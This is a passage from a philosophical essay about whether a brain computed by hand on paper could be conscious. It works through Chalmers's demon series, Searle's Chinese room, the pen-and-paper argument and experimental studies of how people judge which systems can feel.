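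In *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain*, a short notice of the dialogue, Ireson-Paine starts with a single neuron and works up to the book. If a chip replaced one of your neurons, Ireson-Paine argues, you would surely stay conscious, since alcohol does more damage than that. Ireson-Paine then asks about replacing two neurons, two billion and all of them, then about a simulation on a computer and finally one on paper.

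The comparison with alcohol is weaker than it looks. You would also stay conscious if a surgeon removed one neuron without replacing it, so staying conscious after the first replacement doesn't show that the chip contributes anything to your experience.

### How long one second would take

Most of the worker's time goes on the signals that arrive at synapses, because for each one she has to look up a strength and change a total. If each neuron fires 1.4 times a second on average, the brain's 700 trillion synapses receive about 10¹⁵ signals every second. Suppose that each signal takes one written step, that a step takes one second and that the worker never sleeps. Then one second of brain time takes her

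10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 32 million years

Eight billion people who shared the work equally would need 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

| Brain time | One person | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| A spike lasting one millisecond | 32,000 years | 2 minutes |
| A word lasting half a second | 16 million years | 17 hours |
| One second | 32 million years | 35 hours |
| One hour | 114 billion years | 14 years |

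These figures are rough. If neurons fired five times a second, as in the calculation for Block's nation, one person would need about 110 million years to compute each second of brain activity. Computing the brain at the level of molecules would take far longer.

Nobody could compute a brain by hand alone. Sixty years of writing without a break would cover about two millionths of a second of brain activity, so computing a single spike would take more than 500 people, working one after another. The lone clerk in these stories would have to be an institution that lasted longer than any government or language has so far.

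The figure for eight billion people doesn't include the time needed to deliver their results. If each round of work covers a millisecond of brain time, each person writes about 125 steps per round and must then send the results to thousands of others. Sending them by radio might add little time. If they took a day to arrive by post, the thousand rounds in one second of brain time would take nearly three years.

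A delay is only a number in the worker's records, so she avoids the problem that the axles caused. If a signal should take five milliseconds, she marks it in round 100 for use in round 105. She won't start round 105 until she has finished round 104, however long that takes, so no signal can be late. She needs two columns, one for the old values and one for the new. If she overwrote the old values as she went, some neurons would respond to the current round and others to the previous one, and the history would depend on the order in which she visited the pages.

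With two columns, the order of the calculations within a round doesn't affect the results. But neurons that fired together in the brain are now calculated thousands of years apart. A computational functionalist can accept this, because each result still depends on the same earlier results. Someone who thinks experience requires many physical events to happen at once has a reason to deny that the paper brain is conscious. That reason wouldn't apply to the axle brain, where many twists travel at the same time.

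### From a skull full of demons to one

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers tries to connect an ordinary brain to a single worker with slips of paper through a series of changes. He first replaces each neuron with a tiny demon who does its job. Then one demon takes over her neighbour's job as well. Instead of sending signals to the neighbour, she keeps a note of what each of the two neurons is doing. The demons keep merging until only one is left, who runs around the skull updating a slip of paper for each neuron.

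Chalmers thinks the experience survives at every stage, for the reasons he gave about silicon chips. The demon has her own mind, but he considers it irrelevant because she only makes sure that the states of the slips affect one another as the states of the neurons did.

Speed is a problem even for the first demon. Like any part put into a working brain, she has to keep pace with her neighbours, which takes about 10,000 steps a second. The last demon has to take 10¹⁵ steps a second, or one every millionth of a billionth of a second. Light travels only 0.3 microns in that time, less than the width of most bacteria.

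If the demon had to cross ten centimetres of skull at each step, she could take at most three billion steps a second, even at the speed of light, which is enough to do the work of about 300,000 neurons. If she planned her route so that the average trip was a millimetre, she could do the work of about 30 million, still a small part of the brain. Chalmers's principle concerns the actual laws of nature, so a demon who breaks them by moving faster than light gives his argument little support.

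He can avoid this by slowing the system down before the demons merge. Suppose 100 billion demons run the brain at normal speed, and he then slows everything by the same factor, so that one second of brain activity takes 32 million years. Each demon now takes one step about every 3,200 years and is idle in between, so she can take over her neighbour's work without making any signal late. As more demons merge, each has less idle time, until the last demon takes one step a second.

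Chalmers's switch argument doesn't cover the slowdown, but his fading argument does apply to the merging, because the system behaves identically throughout. The merging still changes how the system works physically, since different demons could act at the same time before it, whereas afterwards every influence passes through one demon. A functionalist can say that the slips now play the part of the neurons, each with its own state that affects the others. A defender of integrated information theory would have no reason to expect Φ to stay the same.

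In a 1980 reply to Searle, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. A tiny, very fast demon stimulates each receiving neuron at the moment the signal would have arrived. Searle accepted that the woman could still understand things. He said her neurons kept the right causal powers and only needed some help from the demon.

So Searle doesn't object to an agent intervening at every synapse, even one who could stop. He objects to Chalmers's series as soon as the first neurons are replaced, long before a single demon is doing all the work on paper. People who feel that the problem is having a single worker therefore can't rely on his theory.

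### The Chinese room and the water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself in the place of the paper machine. He sits in a room with a rulebook in English, and people outside pass in Chinese characters. He uses the rules to choose which characters to send back. His replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. The argument was about understanding, but Searle later extended it to consciousness.

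The most obvious reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But a process can run in someone's head without being available to that person. If people asked the man in English about his childhood, he would describe his own, but if they asked in Chinese, his calculations might produce a description of a childhood in Shanghai, and he wouldn't know what he had said. So his honest denial in English that he understands Chinese doesn't show that the process producing the Chinese answers understands nothing. It is also hard to see how he could memorise a brain, because he would need to store 700 trillion connection strengths in a brain that has about that many synapses and is already using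 them.

Searle doesn't specify what the rulebook contains, but what a functionalist has to accept depends on it. If the rulebook were a list of questions and answers, few functionalists would think the room understood anything. (No real book could hold such a list, because there are about 3 × 10⁶⁹ strings of twenty characters drawn from a stock of 3,000, and only about 10⁵⁰ atoms in the earth.) A room whose rulebook copied the workings of a brain would be a much better candidate for understanding.

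Searle considers this in his answer to the "brain simulator reply", in which critics propose a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He imagines a man running the simulation with water pipes instead of symbols. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the man follows a program written in English to open and close the valves. After he has turned the right taps, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could do the whole thing in his imagination. In Searle's view, the program copies only the formal pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

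This closely resembles Leibniz's mill, with a man added to work the valves, and failing to find understanding among the pipes is poor evidence that the system lacks it, for the same reason. The man's role also makes it unclear what the pipes contribute. He takes his instructions from the program, so the water may never affect which valve he opens next. In that case the computation takes place in the program and his records, and the pipes only display the result, like a row of lamps on a computer.

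A better water brain would run without an operator. Water from several pipes would collect in a tank, and when the tank was full enough, a float would open the valves to the next tanks. Each part would then respond directly to the others, as neurons do. Searle would still deny that it understood anything, because it is made of the wrong material, but anyone whose doubts came from the man turning the taps should find this version easier to accept. It would also be much faster than Searle's version, in which the man, turning one tap a second, would need as long as the clerk.

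### Whether the marks or the worker do the causing

When a person computes a brain by hand, each number on paper leads to the next only because the person reads it and decides to go on. In a computer, a voltage on one wire switches a transistor without anyone having to decide anything. So someone who thinks a computer simulation would be conscious might still say that the chain of causes in the paper version is too weak for consciousness.

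If someone changes a written connection strength from 4 to 9, a total that would have fallen short of its threshold may now pass it. Other neurons then fire, and the simulated person may eventually say something different. If the worker has a cold or is in love, the numbers come out the same. What gets written next therefore depends on the earlier marks, and the worker is needed only to carry out the calculation.

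The worker's role is like a power supply's. The voltage that switches a transistor doesn't supply the current that flows through it. Similarly, a neurotransmitter opens channels in a neuron's membrane, but the cell has already spent the energy that drives charge through them. In both cases, a small signal controls a process powered from elsewhere. If this arrangement is good enough in a neuron, it is hard to see why it would be too weak when the signal is written on paper and the worker supplies the energy.

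The worker could still walk out at any time, but power supplies can fail and neurons can die, and we don't conclude that they cause nothing while they work. If she leaves because she is tired of the job, her reason has nothing to do with the numbers, and the effect is the same as a power cut. But if she learned to recognise the patterns that correspond to pain and skipped them out of pity, her decisions would depend on the numbers. The system would then follow different rules from the brain's, and a functionalist could no longer call it a replica.

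She would also make mistakes. At one slip per thousand steps, there would be a trillion in every second of brain time. Many real synapses often fail to release any neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, so a brain can tolerate plenty of small random errors. A misplaced digit can be much worse, since it might turn a synaptic strength of 4 into 4,000. If three people did each step independently and took the majority answer, an error would get through only when two of them slipped on the same step. That would happen about three times in a million steps, but the labour would triple.

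A worker who copied the right numbers from an answer book would produce the same sheets as one who calculated them. But the copied numbers wouldn't depend on one another, so she would be carrying out a replay. A functionalist has to say that an experience occurred during the writing of one stack of paper and not during the writing of an identical one. This is less odd than it sounds, because an honest accountant's books and a forger's perfect copy also look the same, even though only the accountant did the sums.

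The worker who calculates also passes Kanai and Ma's test, at least for most of what she does. She applies the same rule to every neuron, adding up numbers and comparing the total with a threshold, and different numbers would give a different result. So the alternative responses don't depend on idle machinery, as Olympia's did. In a list of questions and answers, by contrast, the response to a different question is on a page that nobody has opened.

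Speeding up the view is another way to make the marks seem more active. At one step a second, a visitor sees a person at a desk with some scraps of paper. If the visitor could watch 32 million years of work in one second, the workers would move too fast to see, and the sheets would seem to fill and change by themselves, with activity spreading among them as it does through tissue. People might then find it easier to believe that something was thinking. But the system would be the same, so either their first impression or their second is unreliable.

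### Rocks in a desert

Joe Antognini, who argues that computation alone isn't enough to produce consciousness, uses rocks in a desert in place of paper. Randall Munroe had drawn a similar scene in his 2008 comic *A Bunch of Rocks*, where a man alone in an endless desert simulates a universe by laying out rows of stones.

Rows of rocks can compute because each row can depend on the one before. Under one simple rule, the man looks at three neighbouring places in the previous row and puts a rock below the middle one unless all three are full, all three are empty or only the left one is full. Mathematicians call this Rule 110, and Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation if the first row is set up correctly. So the man could in principle run a brain with it, though he would need many more steps than the clerk because each step does so little.

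Using rocks instead of written numbers makes it harder to think that any consciousness comes from the numbers' meaning, since a row of stones doesn't look like arithmetic. As on paper, the arrangement of the rocks determines each next step, and the man carries it out by moving them.

Antognini's argument later relies on our freedom to interpret the rocks in different ways. If a rock stands for a firing only because somebody chose to read it that way, another reader might interpret the same rocks as a weather forecast. Schweizer discusses the Simple Mapping Account of computation, which seems to allow this. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that changes in one reflect changes in the other. Sand blowing in the desert could then count as running a brain, like the rock whose states match those of any program.

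*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* replies that arguments of this kind fail on grounds of computational complexity, because somebody has to construct the mapping. With the man's rocks, one short rule for reading a row works for every row. With the sand, somebody has to work out what the brain does at step one thousand before they can pair a state of the sand with the brain's state at that step. The mapping then contains all the results, and the sand does none of the computing.

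That is a good reason not to use sand as a computer, but it doesn't quite answer the question about experience, because how hard a system is for us to interpret might have nothing to do with whether it feels anything. A functionalist can instead repeat the reply to the dust theory that moving one rock changes the later rows, but moving one grain of sand doesn't change the rest of the pairing to match. The dependence among the rocks exists whether or not anyone interprets them.

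The reply doesn't resolve Antognini's basic doubt. Someone can agree that the rocks perform one computation and that the sand doesn't perform it, yet still doubt that performing it feels like anything.

### The pen-and-paper argument

A general version of the argument appears on Computational Functionalism Debate, a website that the Co-Sentience Initiative announced in November 2025 as a collection of 42 arguments for and against digital consciousness. It assumes that some algorithm would be conscious when run on a computer. Someone could carry out the same algorithm, including its matrix multiplications, with pen and paper. If computational functionalism is true, this handwritten calculation would produce the same experience, which could be exactly what you are feeling this second.

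The writer could begin a thousand years from now and take another thousand years to finish, and the experience would still last no longer than your second. (At one step a second, finishing within a thousand years would take about 32,000 people.) The experience would also have to belong to some physical structure spread among the sheets. The Co-Sentience Initiative's announcement adds that such experiences would not causally influence themselves or anything else.

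The last claim is doubtful. If functionalism is true, the experience consists in the computation, which determines what the simulated person says. When Achilles reads out an answer from Einstein's book and changes his mind because of it, the computation has affected him. The ink and the worker's hand do all the causing only in the sense that the chemistry of the synapses does in a brain. If that made the simulated person's experiences powerless, it would make ordinary experiences powerless too.

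The site lists two replies. A functionalist could accept that the paper is conscious and deny that the strangeness of this conclusion counts against it, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are strange too. The site answers that if she rejects panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of experience, because of its strange consequences, she needs to explain why strangeness counts there and not here. This is fair, but she may have other reasons to reject panpsychism, such as the lack of any account of how tiny experiences would combine into a person's.

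The other reply adds a condition to functionalism. Perhaps a computation has to be concentrated enough in space and time to produce experience, and the thermodynamics of carrying it out might explain why. According to the site, such a condition could be hard to justify and would weaken some of the usual reasons for being a functionalist, though it might lead to testable predictions.

It is also hard to say what should be concentrated. Energy seems a poor choice. A brain uses about 20 watts, which at 10¹⁵ signals a second is a fifty-trillionth of a joule per signal. A resting worker uses about 100 watts, so at one step a second she uses 100 joules per step, several thousand trillion times more. Even per litre, a brain's power is only about twelve times a human body's. A limit based on the rate of computing would separate the two cases better. The brain handles roughly 800 trillion signals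 per litre every second, while a worker in a small office of 30 cubic metres handles one signal a second in 30,000 litres.

Such a limit excludes the clerk, but the two rates differ by a factor of about 10¹⁹, and the limit could fall almost anywhere between them. The axle brain, the slow copy and Block's nation all lie in that range. A functionalist who draws the line where the examples begin to feel strange is only restating her intuition. She needs an independent reason for a particular figure, and nobody has offered one.

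Even so, the added condition shows that the pen-and-paper argument may rule out less than it seems to. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* separates challenges to computational functionalism from challenges to digital consciousness. If a computation must also be concentrated to produce consciousness, running the right computation isn't enough, so computational functionalism is false. But a fast, compact computer might still be conscious.

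The argument led to a short exchange after someone posting as Vasco copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that digital computers perform only AND, OR and NOT operations, and that he couldn't see how any set of these could be conscious. A commenter called Toby replied that if the brain obeys the known laws of physics, someone with unlimited ink and paper could simulate yours, and the simulation would have all your opinions. He then asked you to suppose that the simulation was all that had ever existed of you. He found it harder to believe that you would never have been conscious than that the paper was conscious.

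Toby's question is effective because it puts you in the place of the person simulated on paper. But it also assumes part of what it is meant to support. If the simulation isn't conscious, you never existed in his story, and someone else's calculations merely produced sentences like yours.

Vasco first objects that the simulation would be too large. If space is continuous, copying a brain fully might take infinite resources. If space comes in pieces the size of the Planck volume, which is far smaller than any particle, a brain contains about 2.8 × 10¹⁰¹ of them. Copying it would then take more bits than there are atoms in the universe, a number he puts at about 10⁸⁰. Toby replies that the original argument already ignores practical limits, that a finite approximation would probably be enough, and that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold.

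He is referring to the Bekenstein bound, which for a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* allows at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. A brain of 1.5 kilograms with a radius of about 6.7 centimetres can therefore hold no more than about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is smaller than Vasco's figure by a factor of about 10⁵⁹. A replica at the level of neurons would need far less again, since it has to store only some 700 trillion strengths and a few other numbers for each cell.

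They also disagree about whether a fast spaceship really slows a brain down, which depends on whose clock one uses. Vasco suggests a frozen brain as a closer comparison and thinks frozen brains aren't conscious. But a functionalist agrees that a brain has no experiences while it is frozen, just as Einstein's book has none while it is closed, because the brain has stopped and none of its states leads to another.

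Vasco's best point rests on his belief that consciousness depends on the algorithm, meaning the steps between input and output, and on how something physically carries out those steps. He thinks an infinitely large table of replies would have practically no consciousness, even though it could reproduce everything a person says. He then claims that pen and paper can reproduce a computer's algorithm, but that for a human being they can reproduce only the inputs and outputs.

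The second half of this doesn't follow from the first. Achilles works through the firing of each neuron rather than looking up Einstein's replies in a table, so if those firings are the steps of the brain's algorithm, he is following it. Vasco could answer that the brain's algorithm involves continuous processes that no list of written steps can capture exactly, or that the physical process matters as well as the steps. For the first answer, he would need some evidence that the tiny errors in a good approximation affect experience. The second is consistent, but it assumes that computational functionalism is false, which the pen-and-paper argument was supposed to show.

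## What produces the intuitions, and how far to trust them

Toby and Vasco's disagreement about the paper brain was largely a clash of intuitions, as are many arguments about altered brains. It would help to know what causes these intuitions, because only some causes give us reason to take them seriously. Psychologists and philosophers have some evidence about this, though most of it concerns systems much simpler than a brain on paper.

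### A poll about replaying a brain

The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro polled Twitter users on a version of the replay case, which SelfAwarePatterns describes in the blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* In her scenario, you wave to yourself in a mirror for thirty seconds while a device records every spike in your brain. Schapiro then changed the set-up step by step and asked whether you would still have a similar experience of seeing yourself wave.

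| What happens to your neurons | Said yes | Lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage clamps make them repeat the recorded spikes | 70% | 30% |
| The same, with neurotransmitters blocked at every synapse | 28% | 60% |
| The same, with the neurons in laboratories around the world | 24% | 14% |
| The same, but a mix-up over time zones puts the spikes in the wrong order | 11% | 54% |

The last column gives the share of people still saying yes who stopped saying yes at each step. The calculation assumes that the same people answered every question and that nobody went from no back to yes.

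By far the largest drop in votes for consciousness came when the synapses stopped working. This is odd if the clamp controls every neuron completely, as it does in the version by Gidon and colleagues. The synapses then have no effect on the firing even in the first replay, so a functionalist would already deny consciousness there, and blocking the synapses would not change that answer. Perhaps the voters cared whether the synapses were working and didn't ask whether they were affecting anything. They may also have pictured a looser replay, in which the recording mixes with the brain's own activity. SelfAwarePatterns thinks you might be conscious during the first replay because your synapses could still connect it with your memories. With the synapses blocked, you would remember nothing afterwards.

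The share of people saying yes fell by only four points when the neurons were moved around the world. This is weak evidence against the idea that the scattered brain seems unconscious because of the distance. The people still saying yes had already accepted that neurons needn't communicate, so they weren't a good sample of people who worry about distance. Also, if different people answered the two questions, each question would have needed about 900 votes to distinguish a four-point gap from chance.

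The main problem with the poll is that the voters were people who came across a neuroscientist's thread and chose to answer. Their percentages are therefore very weak evidence of what the public thinks, and more votes wouldn't fix that. Everyone also saw the steps in the same order, and nobody knows how they would have judged the scattered neurons without the earlier steps. Opinions about the case can shift quickly. The reader who had told SelfAwarePatterns about the thread at first thought the experience lasted to the end, but after reading the post he thought it stopped at the first replay.

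### Firms, robots and people with computers in their heads

Experimental philosophers have asked similar questions under better conditions. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people readily said a firm called Acme Corporation had beliefs and intentions, but were reluctant to say it had feelings. In Scientific American, Knobe describes later work in which people attributed a wide range of mental states to both God and Google, but were again reluctant to attribute feelings to either. If most people think this way, Block's doubts about the nation of China would not be peculiar to philosophers.

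Sytsma and Machery object that Acme differs from a person in what it does as well as in what it's made of. A company has no skin to burn and doesn't cry out, so someone could have purely functional reasons for denying that it feels pain. Block's nation is supposed to match a person's functional organisation, and Acme is far from matching it. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would deny feelings to a group that did match.

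The result is also fragile. Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian found the same pattern in Hong Kong, but with a smaller gap between groups and individuals than in the United States. Later experiments with better-matched sentences didn't find that people treated feelings differently from other mental states. In one comparison, "Microsoft is feeling depressed" sounded no worse to people than "Microsoft is depressed", although only the first sentence mentions feeling.

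In *Collective Emotions* (2025), Wu, Houlihan and colleagues told 150 people stories about either a lawyer or a law firm. In one story, the lawyer or firm buys broad patents and uses them to extract money from small organisations. The lawyer or firm then hears from the former head of a charity that the lawsuits have destroyed, stops making claims and starts donating to food banks. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the lawyer or firm experienced each of fifteen emotions, including guilt, joy and fear. Across all combinations of story and emotion, the average ratings for the lawyer and the firm were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.97.

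So people readily talk about a firm's guilt, but they may not mean that the firm feels anything beyond what its partners feel. Each story also strongly suggested a particular emotion, which would produce a high correlation even if participants were speaking loosely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one pair of agents and didn't ask about bodily responses such as turning pale, for which answers about a firm and a lawyer might differ. They also didn't ask about physical pain, the example Block and Maudlin rely on.

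Huebner ran an experiment that comes closer to the replacement cases. He described someone called David to 95 people. Depending on the group, David had a human body or a robot's body, controlled by a human brain or by a computer. Participants said how far they agreed that David had a certain belief and that he felt pain. They ascribed beliefs to all four versions of David about equally. Pain was different:

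| David's body and controller | Agreed that he feels pain |
|---|---|
| Human body, human brain | 18 of 22 |
| Human body, computer | 11 of 25 (8 disagreed) |
| Robot body, human brain | 9 of 23 (7 disagreed) |

The fully human David received clearly higher ratings than the other three, which included a robot with a computer. The ratings for those three did not differ reliably from one another, but with about two dozen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

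The second row roughly corresponds to Chalmers's Robot. More participants agreed than disagreed that a man with a computer for a brain feels pain, and the rest took no side. This doesn't fit the common claim that everybody finds a conscious machine absurd. In the third row, David had a human brain, but most participants still didn't agree that he felt pain, which is evidence against the view that people simply look for living brain tissue. His robot body seems to count against him, although no theory of consciousness gives much weight to whether a body is made of metal.

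### Eyes, movement and the look of an agent

One explanation for these judgements is that people look for signs of agency. In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011), Arico, Fiala and colleagues propose the AGENCY model, in which certain simple features automatically lead people to treat something as an agent. These include eyes, distinctive movement and behaviour that responds to events. Treating something as an agent inclines people to think it is conscious, though they can override this inclination. Under the model, people don't have this inclination towards anything they don't see as an agent.

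To test the model, they gave people 120 pairs of a thing and a property, such as an insect and "feels pain", with two seconds to accept or reject each pair. People ascribed pain, happiness or anger to insects 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for plants and 6 per cent for both vehicles and moving natural objects. People took longer to reject a feeling for an insect than for a vehicle, as if they had to overcome an inclination to say yes.

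The speed of the task helps catch first reactions but makes the results less relevant to readers who have thought about a case for an hour. Insects also differ from cars in more ways than the model includes. People know that insects are animals and may have applied a general belief that animals feel things. The low figure for plants shows that being alive wasn't enough, but it doesn't show whether people were responding to insects looking like agents or to their being animals.

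Robots are also a problem for the model. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people credit robots with some agency but almost no experience. One plausible reply is that the study used a more demanding idea of agency, which included planning and self-control. Another is that people feel inclined to credit a robot with experience but override the inclination because they know it is a machine. If people can always override it, though, then their failure to credit something with experience is only weak evidence against the model.

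If the model is even roughly right, we can predict which of the altered brains will seem conscious. A clerk's stack of paper has no eyes and doesn't move, and the people who tend it would be dead long before it responded to anything. The half-silicon Joe has a face and chats about a basketball game. We should expect readers to think that Joe is conscious and the paper isn't, whether or not they are right. Einstein's book falls between the two because it is only paper but talks to Achilles. That may be why it seems friendlier than Block's nation.

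### Whether describing the mechanism hides the mind

In *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, Adleberg (2013) uses the AGENCY model to argue that philosophers have unknowingly influenced their readers. Leibniz, Block and Searle all explain what a system does in terms of its parts. Adleberg argues that people who understand a system this way stop seeing it as an agent and so don't think of it as conscious. How a system is described has no bearing on whether it is conscious, so she concludes that these intuitions aren't reliable.

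She draws on three kinds of evidence:

- **Moving shapes.** In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. When they asked 34 viewers to describe what happened, all but one spoke of the shapes as agents. Shapes that move in a straight line at a constant speed don't have this effect, perhaps because a single push would explain the motion.
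- **Descriptions of people.** Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran described people's decisions in terms of either brain processes or thoughts and plans. Readers of the first description were less likely to say that the person had free will or was responsible for what they did.
- **Brain scans.** Anthony Jack and colleagues scanned people while they reasoned about other minds or about mechanical puzzles. Each task raised activity in a network of brain regions that the other suppressed.

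None of these experiments tested whether a mechanistic description makes a system seem less conscious. Someone could think that brain chemistry removes a person's responsibility and still think that the person was in agony. The scans show that people find it hard to think about minds and mechanisms at the same moment, but a reader can think about the mechanism first and the mind a minute later. Adleberg suggested a direct test but didn't run it. Everyone would read the same account of a system such as the Chinese room, but some would see pictures of the man inside looking up rules, and others would see pictures of the room from outside, conversing with Chinese speakers. If her thesis is right, the second group would ascribe more feelings to the room.

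The step about irrelevance also needs care, because a description can give the reader relevant evidence even though it can't change whether a system is conscious. Finding a small loudspeaker and a recording inside a talking doll may suppress a child's judgement that the doll is sad, and rightly so. Adleberg would have to show that Block's and Searle's descriptions suppress readers' judgements of consciousness for the wrong reason.

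She does have one good argument for this, which is familiar from Leibniz's mill. An ordinary person also seems unconscious when described as a set of interacting parts. Bayes' rule shows why that matters:

odds after = odds before × P(seems unconscious, if it is conscious) / P(seems unconscious, if it isn't)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of conscious systems and 99 per cent of unconscious ones would seem unconscious to someone reading about their parts. Noticing that a system seems unconscious should then multiply the reader's odds that it is conscious by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. A reader who began at 50 per cent should drop only to about 48 per cent. The intuition could feel overwhelming and still be almost no evidence, because it would arise almost as often for conscious systems as for unconscious ones.

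David Barnett's rival explanation is that people expect a conscious being to have no parts. He starts from the fact that nobody thinks a pair of people could be a single conscious subject, and reaches this conclusion after considering the number, nature, relations and structure of the parts. The expectation would explain the reaction to every scattered, wired or hand-run brain. As evidence against it, Adleberg cites an experiment by Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres in which viewers ascribed desires and intentions to clusters of shapes and counted each cluster as one character. She admits that the viewers may have seen each cluster as a single object. Barnett thinks the expectation is false, so on either explanation people would doubt that Block's nation was conscious even if it were.

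There is some evidence that philosophers have different intuitions about consciousness from other people, though Adleberg says she knows of none. Sytsma and Machery found that people without training in philosophy tend to say that a simple robot can see red, which philosophers find odd. This doesn't show that philosophers' greater practice with strange cases makes them better judges. Philosophers may only understand "see" differently, or have a theory to protect.

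Evidence about where an intuition comes from can't settle the question the intuition is about. The "hard problem" of consciousness is explaining why physical processes give rise to experience at all. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, a report of four studies, finds that few people intuit that such a problem exists, and that those who do so have the intuition for reasons unrelated to the nature of consciousness. It concludes that consciousness isn't so problematic. That goes too far, because few people are puzzled by why time has a direction, yet physicists still have to explain it.

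### Dennett's complaint about scale

Dennett thought these stories mislead because they leave too much out. In reply to Searle, he argued that any program able to hold a real conversation in Chinese would need an enormous, many-layered structure full of knowledge about the world. He thought Searle's readers picture a man with a few slips of paper, see that he understands nothing and assume that more slips wouldn't help, so they judge the program without having imagined it.

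The numbers for the paper brain support him. A reader who tries hard might picture the clerk filling in a thousand lines. At 10¹⁵ signals a second, with one line per signal, that covers a trillionth of a second of brain activity. The reader is right that nothing in this picture amounts to a headache, but nobody would expect to find one in a trillionth of a second of a living brain's activity either.

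Scale isn't a complete answer, because someone who doubts that following a rule could ever produce a feeling won't be persuaded by the number of rules. Dennett can fairly say that people fail to imagine the whole system, but this only removes a reason to think it unconscious. To show that it is conscious, he needs functionalism or another theory that explains what the detail they fail to imagine contributes.

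Dennett's complaint also fits badly with Adleberg's thesis, although both want readers to distrust the same intuitions. Dennett wants the storyteller to describe more of the machinery. If Adleberg is right, describing more of it will make the system seem even less like an agent, and readers will be surer than before that it feels nothing. An experimenter could compare a short description of the Chinese room with a long one that explains its memory, its goals and its knowledge of the speaker, while avoiding words like "goals" that would prompt readers to see an agent. If the long description made people more willing to ascribe feelings, that would favor Dennett's diagnosis over Adleberg's.

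### When small steps add up

The intuition that paper can't feel often meets an opposing one, that replacing a single neuron can't matter. This second intuition can lead from a living brain to almost anything, in the manner of an ancient puzzle called the sorites, or paradox of the heap:

1. A person with no artificial neurons is conscious.
2. If a person with *n* artificial neurons is conscious, so is a person with *n* + 1.
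3. So a person whose neurons are all artificial is conscious.

The second premise seems safe for any particular *n*, but the same reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to adding neurons to an empty skull, which isn't conscious. If adding one neuron could never make an unconscious skull conscious, nobody could build a conscious brain one neuron at a time, however many neurons they added or how well they connected them. So either a single neuron can sometimes make the difference, or consciousness has no sharp boundary for a single neuron to cross. Anyone who relies on the premise for chips has to explain why it fails for the skull.

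Being nearly certain about each step doesn't help much. Suppose that each replacement had a one-in-a-billion chance of removing a person's experience, independently of the others. Over 100 billion replacements, the chance of her keeping it would be

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰

which is practically zero. Real replacements wouldn't be independent, since silicon either can or can't support experience and this would affect every chip in the same way. The sum shows only that confidence about one replacement doesn't carry over to all of them.

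A series of steps can also do harm even if each step is harmless on its own. No single molecule of an anaesthetic puts a patient under, but a full dose does. Likewise, the axle brain could tolerate one late axle but not billions. In both examples, experience could be lost so gradually that no one would notice a difference between one stage and the next.

Gidon and colleagues cut up the replayed brain in small steps. They argue that anyone who thinks the experience survives the removal of the visual cortex shouldn't change their answer after any later cut. This is fair to someone who thinks only the firing matters, because no cut changes the firing. It is less fair to someone who thinks the brain's electromagnetic field matters a little and that one region contributes only part of it. Each cut would weaken the field, so that person could consistently say that the experience survives the first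 cut but is gone after the thousandth.

Chalmers's fading argument is more careful than the heap argument, because he considers the possibility that consciousness is lost gradually and gives a separate reason to reject it. His reply about people falling asleep also applies to the anaesthetic. But readers may find the argument more convincing than they should, because the intuition that "one neuron can't matter" has already partly persuaded them.

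The AGENCY model gives another reason to distrust how natural the series feels. At every stage, Joe has a face, watches the game and complains of a headache. Those cues would make him seem conscious even if he had stopped feeling anything several billion neurons earlier in the series. If we discount the intuition about paper because paper lacks these cues, we should also discount the intuition about Joe, who has all of them.

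The cues are of some use in ordinary life, where almost everything that has eyes and responds flexibly to its surroundings is an animal, and many animals presumably feel pain. They work because how a thing looks and behaves is usually a good guide to what is inside it. The thought experiments deliberately separate the two. Joe behaves like a person but is made of unfamiliar parts, while the paper brain is organised like a person's brain but shows none of the usual behaviour. People who learned to rely on these cues from cats and dogs could easily misjudge either case.
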